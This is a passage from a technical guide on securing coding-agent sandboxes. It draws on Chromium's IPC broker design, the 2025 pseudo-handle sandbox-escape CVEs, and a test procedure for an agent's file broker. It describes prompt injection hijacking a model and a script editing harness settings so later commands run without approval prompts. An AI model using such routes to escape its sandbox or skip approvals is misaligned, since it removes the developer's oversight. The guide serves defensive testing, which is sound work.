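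Chromium's *IPC Reviews* compares the browser process to an operating system kernel and the messages it accepts to system calls. Chromium's developers want a security reviewer to look at every change to those messages, including simple ones. *Mojo/IPC Security Review Reference* (dcheng, ajgo and colleagues, 2022) explains that a bug in this code can let an attacker move from a confined process to a privileged one, which makes the bug more severe.

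### The confused deputy

An attacker can sometimes misuse a privileged program's access without taking over the program. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also saved usage statistics in a system folder, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The same folder held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

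Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Extra checks in the compiler wouldn't have worked well, because users had good reasons to send output to other folders, and a ban on the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

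Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. A file descriptor can serve as a capability. In the UT Austin lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher with limited access opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler, so the compiler doesn't open any file by a name the user supplied.

A file broker can't avoid the problem this way, because its job is to receive a path and return a handle. When the broker opens the file, the kernel checks only whether the developer has access, so the broker has to check whether `run-tests.sh` should have it.

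### Using the requester's own rules

Each of Chromium's small Linux brokers serves one target and holds one list of permissions, so it can't apply another target's rules by mistake. The browser process serves many renderers at once and has to keep their permissions separate.

*IPC Reviews* gives the example of a `GetCookies` message that takes a web address and returns its cookies, which often keep a user logged in. A renderer showing an email site would normally request only that site's cookies, but an attacker who controlled the renderer could request a bank's. If the browser trusted the address in the message, it would be a confused deputy.

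As with saved passwords, the browser can rely on its own record of the renderer's site. Chromium gives each renderer a cookie service restricted to that renderer's site. Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide* calls it a design error, and quite possibly a vulnerability, if a message requires a renderer to identify its site to the browser.

Sometimes the renderer has to supply something sensitive, such as the name of a file to download. The browser shouldn't save a download to `~/.bashrc`, which contains commands that the shell runs when it starts, just because a renderer requested that path. The guide recommends accepting only a file name, removing risky features such as leading dots, and having the browser add the download folder's path. If the renderer sends a full path anyway, the browser should kill the renderer, because one that hasn't been compromised wouldn't send a full path.

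A broker for a coding agent can't be so strict. Ordinary build tools use full paths, relative paths and paths with `..` in them, so an odd path doesn't prove that a program is hostile. The broker can still get the requester's identity from the kernel, as nono does with the process ID in each notification. But if it applies the same rules to every program in the session, a malicious package gets the same access as the test runner.

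### Two flaws in passing handles

In 2025, Google fixed two flaws in Mojo, Chromium's ordinary IPC system. Both involved the wrong handle and could let an attacker escape the sandbox on Windows.

Attackers were already using the first, CVE-2025-2783, when Google fixed it in March. Help Net Security's *Italian-made spyware Dante linked to Chrome zero-day exploitation campaign* quotes researchers who were puzzled because the attack did nothing obviously forbidden. The attack used pseudo-handles, values that Windows interprets without looking them up in the process's handle table, such as -1 for the current process and -2 for the current thread.

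The pseudo handles -1 and -2 refer to different things depending on which process uses them. When the browser receives a handle from a renderer, it may call the Windows function `DuplicateHandle` to make its own copy. In *Investigate Windows Chromium pseudo handle issue*, mccr8 asked whether Firefox, which had similar code, had the same problem, and Mozilla developers then tested the function. They found that if the other process supplies -1, Windows returns a handle to that other process, which it could already control. If it supplies -2, Windows returns a handle to a thread in the process making the copy. If a privileged process later sent this handle back, the confined process would gain control of one of the privileged process's threads.

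Chromium's Linux broker rewrites paths under `/proc/self/` for the same reason. Chromium's developers made Mojo refuse to send or receive pseudo-handles. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025), the first fixed version was Chrome 134.0.6998.177.

Firefox's developers fixed their version of the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-2857* describes it as a way to make the parent process return "an unintentionally powerful handle". Mozilla now checks for every value from -1 to -12 before copying a handle, because a comment in Chromium's code reports that automated tests had found problems with values as low as -12. The developers also asked Microsoft to change the function, but Microsoft planned only to clarify its documentation. Programs that copy handles from untrusted processes therefore still need their own check.

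A pseudo-handle can cause trouble even if no attacker sends one. Chromium's *Security guidelines for HANDLEs on Windows* warns that -1 is also the value Windows uses for an invalid handle. If the browser fails to open a file for a renderer and duplicates the result without checking it, the renderer receives a handle to the browser process itself.

A researcher known as Micky reported the second flaw, CVE-2025-4609, on 22 April 2025. It let a compromised renderer obtain privileged handles from the browser. Risky Business' *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug* reports that the first flaw inspired the search. Micky's demonstration escaped the sandbox in 70% to 80% of attempts, according to Kovacs's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. Google called the flaw a "very complex logic bug" and paid its maximum reward for a sandbox escape, more than twice its highest single reward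 of the previous year.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-4609* (2025) gives the cause only as an incorrect handle and lists Chrome 136.0.7103.113 as the fixed version. Later Chromium code limits this kind of mistake. In version 139 of Chromium's *transport.h* (2022), each end of a connection on Windows kept its own record of whether the other process was trusted. Mojo used the record to restrict what it transferred, and the record wasn't sent in messages, so a renderer couldn't simply claim to be trusted. The default was still "trusted", though the code included a note to reverse it.

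Gough's abstract for the talk *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)* distinguishes both flaws from memory errors, which a safer programming language can often prevent. The code ran as written, but its developers had missed a case. After the immediate repairs, the Chrome team worked on what *Q2 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) calls "structural weaknesses" in how Mojo passes handles.

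A handle gives access without another permission check, so the code that copies and sends handles needs as much testing as the policy. A broker can check a path correctly and still undo the sandbox by returning the wrong handle.

### Similar flaws in 2026

Chrome's security records for 2026 include other cases in which privileged code trusted a renderer too much. Averlon's *CVE-2026-14095* describes a failure to enforce policy in the browser process, and Averlon's *CVE-2026-11056* describes code that keeps websites apart but didn't check its input well enough. Either flaw could potentially let an attacker who had already taken over a renderer escape the sandbox. Debian lists a flaw in Chrome on Android before version 157.0.8103.38 that could let such an attacker read memory outside the sandbox. None of these descriptions mentions handles.

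Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) lists 230 security fixes in one September release. Most of them may not involve the broker, and the number doesn't show that Chrome is getting less secure. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) attributes a rise in reported bugs to AI models that are getting better at finding them. The Chrome security team is moving the component that tracks each renderer's permissions to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Attackers can use the same kind of models to look for bugs in a coding agent's broker, which may have far fewer maintainers.

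A coding agent's sandbox can also fail where no broker is involved. The nono flaw that NVD lists as CVE-2026-47128, for example, came from a local channel the broker didn't cover.

### Protect the files that control the harness

Chromium's broker keeps its policy out of the target's reach, but a coding agent's harness reads much of its policy from ordinary files, some of them in the project folder where the agent works. These include settings, rule files, skills, and hooks that may run with the user's full access. If `run-tests.sh` could edit one of these files, it wouldn't have to leave the sandbox, because the change would take effect when the harness loaded the file.

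Codex reduces this risk by making some paths read-only even in folders where commands can otherwise write. OpenAI lists `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, and the protection covers everything inside them. If `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, Codex protects that folder too. The operating system enforces these limits, so they still apply if a prompt injection has hijacked the model.

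But they don't apply to a command that runs outside the sandbox. If the developer approves `run-tests.sh` that way, the script can change the harness's settings in the project or the home folder. For example, it could add an allow rule that lets later commands run without a prompt. A read-only handle to `test.toml` doesn't create this risk.

Read-only paths also can't help if a developer downloads a repository that already contains a `.codex` folder with hostile settings. Depending on the setup, Codex may run in read-only mode until the developer marks the folder as trusted, so the developer can inspect it first.

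The agent must also be able to edit some files that are dangerous to run. Codex can't make `run-tests.sh` read-only if the task includes repairing it. The developer should therefore review the changes before running the script in an ordinary terminal, where it has the developer's full access.

### List every route out of the target

This procedure assumes a broker like nono's serving the shop project. The reviewer should use a test machine or a separate user account, with the same software the developer has and decoy files in place of real keys. According to Chromium, its sandbox design assumes that important resources have correct permissions and that third-party software hasn't weakened the system. A test on an empty machine could miss cases where either assumption is false.

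First, the reviewer lists every way a program could affect something outside the sandbox. Each route should either be closed or go through a broker that checks the request. A small test program, run in place of `run-tests.sh`, can then try each route.

| Route | Expected result | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Files outside the project | The broker checks each request | The program reads a decoy key without a request in the log |
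| Inherited handles and environment variables | Only the intended ones are present | The program starts with an open private file or a login token |
| Child processes | They have the same limits as their parent | A child opens a file that its parent couldn't |
| Network | Connections go through the proxy | A test server receives a direct connection |
| Local services | Only listed services are reachable | An unlisted service answers |
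| The agent's other tools | Each tool has its own limits | The Read tool returns a decoy key that shell commands can't read |

Codex has a command that helps with the first row. On Linux, the reviewer can try to read a decoy under the strict shop profile:

```
codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile shop cat ~/decoy-key
```

If this prints the file's contents, the profile isn't working as intended. The macOS version's `--log-denials` option logs what the sandbox refused. These commands test only the sandbox's fixed limits, so the reviewer still has to test any broker separately.

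### Send bad requests and inspect the results

Ordinary programs send mostly well-formed requests, so running the project's tests won't show how the broker handles bad ones. The reviewer should send requests with an empty path, a very long path, unknown flags, or a missing field. *IPC Reviews* gives the example of a message that should contain the three coordinates of a point. The receiver has to check that three numbers arrived, because a hostile sender could send two or four. Defining a message type with exactly three fields would be safer, because then nobody could send the wrong number of coordinates.

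The order of messages matters too. Mozilla's *IPC & remote decoding* tells Firefox reviewers to allow for messages that arrive late, twice or not at all. To test a file broker for this, a reviewer could cancel a request while the developer is answering the prompt, or send two copies of the same request at once.

The broker should refuse each bad request and keep working. A crash is a failure even if no file opens, because it stops the agent and may point to a memory error that an attacker could exploit. Fuzzing tools can generate many damaged requests. Chromium's Mojo code also has a hook that lets tests corrupt the handles in a message to check how the receiver responds.

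When the broker grants a request, the reviewer should inspect the handle as well as the reply. If the request was to read `test.toml`, the handle should refer to that file and refuse writes. The broker has failed if the handle refers to another file, a folder or a process, or if the target received a second handle that it didn't request. A test that checked only whether the broker replied "yes" or "no" could miss flaws like the two in Chromium.

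The reviewer should also switch a symbolic link to a decoy file after the broker checks the path but before it opens the file. If the target receives the decoy, the broker has a time-of-check race.

### Break the approval step

Next, the reviewer makes each part of the approval process fail. The approval service could be offline or return nonsense, or a prompt could expire unanswered. Each time, the target should get an error, and if the file opens, the broker has failed the test. With per-command approval, the test fails if a command runs without a valid answer.

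Codex doesn't run an action if the harness can't prepare the review, complete it or read the reviewer's answer. It also doesn't run the action if the review times out, which OpenAI's documentation treats as a separate result.

Tests should also cover errors after approval. In one such test, the reviewer can approve a request and then delete the file before the broker opens it. The target should receive a "no such file" error and no handle, since Chromium's guidelines show how a failed open can otherwise expose the broker.

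A broker that denies requests when it lacks information will sometimes block legitimate work. Chrome's team had this problem with the component that tracks renderers' permissions. By early 2026, the team had eliminated almost all cases in which a check failed because information was missing. Supplying the missing information is safer than allowing the request by default.

### Try to change the policy and the log

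The test program should try to edit, rename and replace every file that controls the harness from inside the sandbox. It should also try to create any of these files that don't exist yet, because OpenAI describes the protection for `.codex` and `.agents` as applying when those folders exist. The sandbox fails the test if a write succeeds and the harness might load the result. The reviewer should restart the harness before deciding whether the sandbox passed, since many settings take effect only in the next session.

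The broker should write the log and store it outside the sandbox. If the target can delete or change entries, the log isn't reliable. The reviewer should also request a path that contains a line break. If the broker doesn't escape the line break, the text after it will start a new line in the log, which could look like a genuine entry for a request that nobody made.

A confined script can't edit a log in the developer's home folder, but a command approved to run outside the sandbox could. To keep a reliable record of those commands, the harness has to send the log somewhere the developer's account can't change it. Codex can export approval decisions and tool results to a separate collector, but this is off by default.

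The last test is to run the real `run-tests.sh`. The script should finish, and `test.toml` should be the only file it needs from the broker. A broker that refused everything would pass most of the checks above, but the developer would soon go back to running the script outside the sandbox. The reviewer should repeat the whole procedure after each update to the harness, the sandbox or the operating system.
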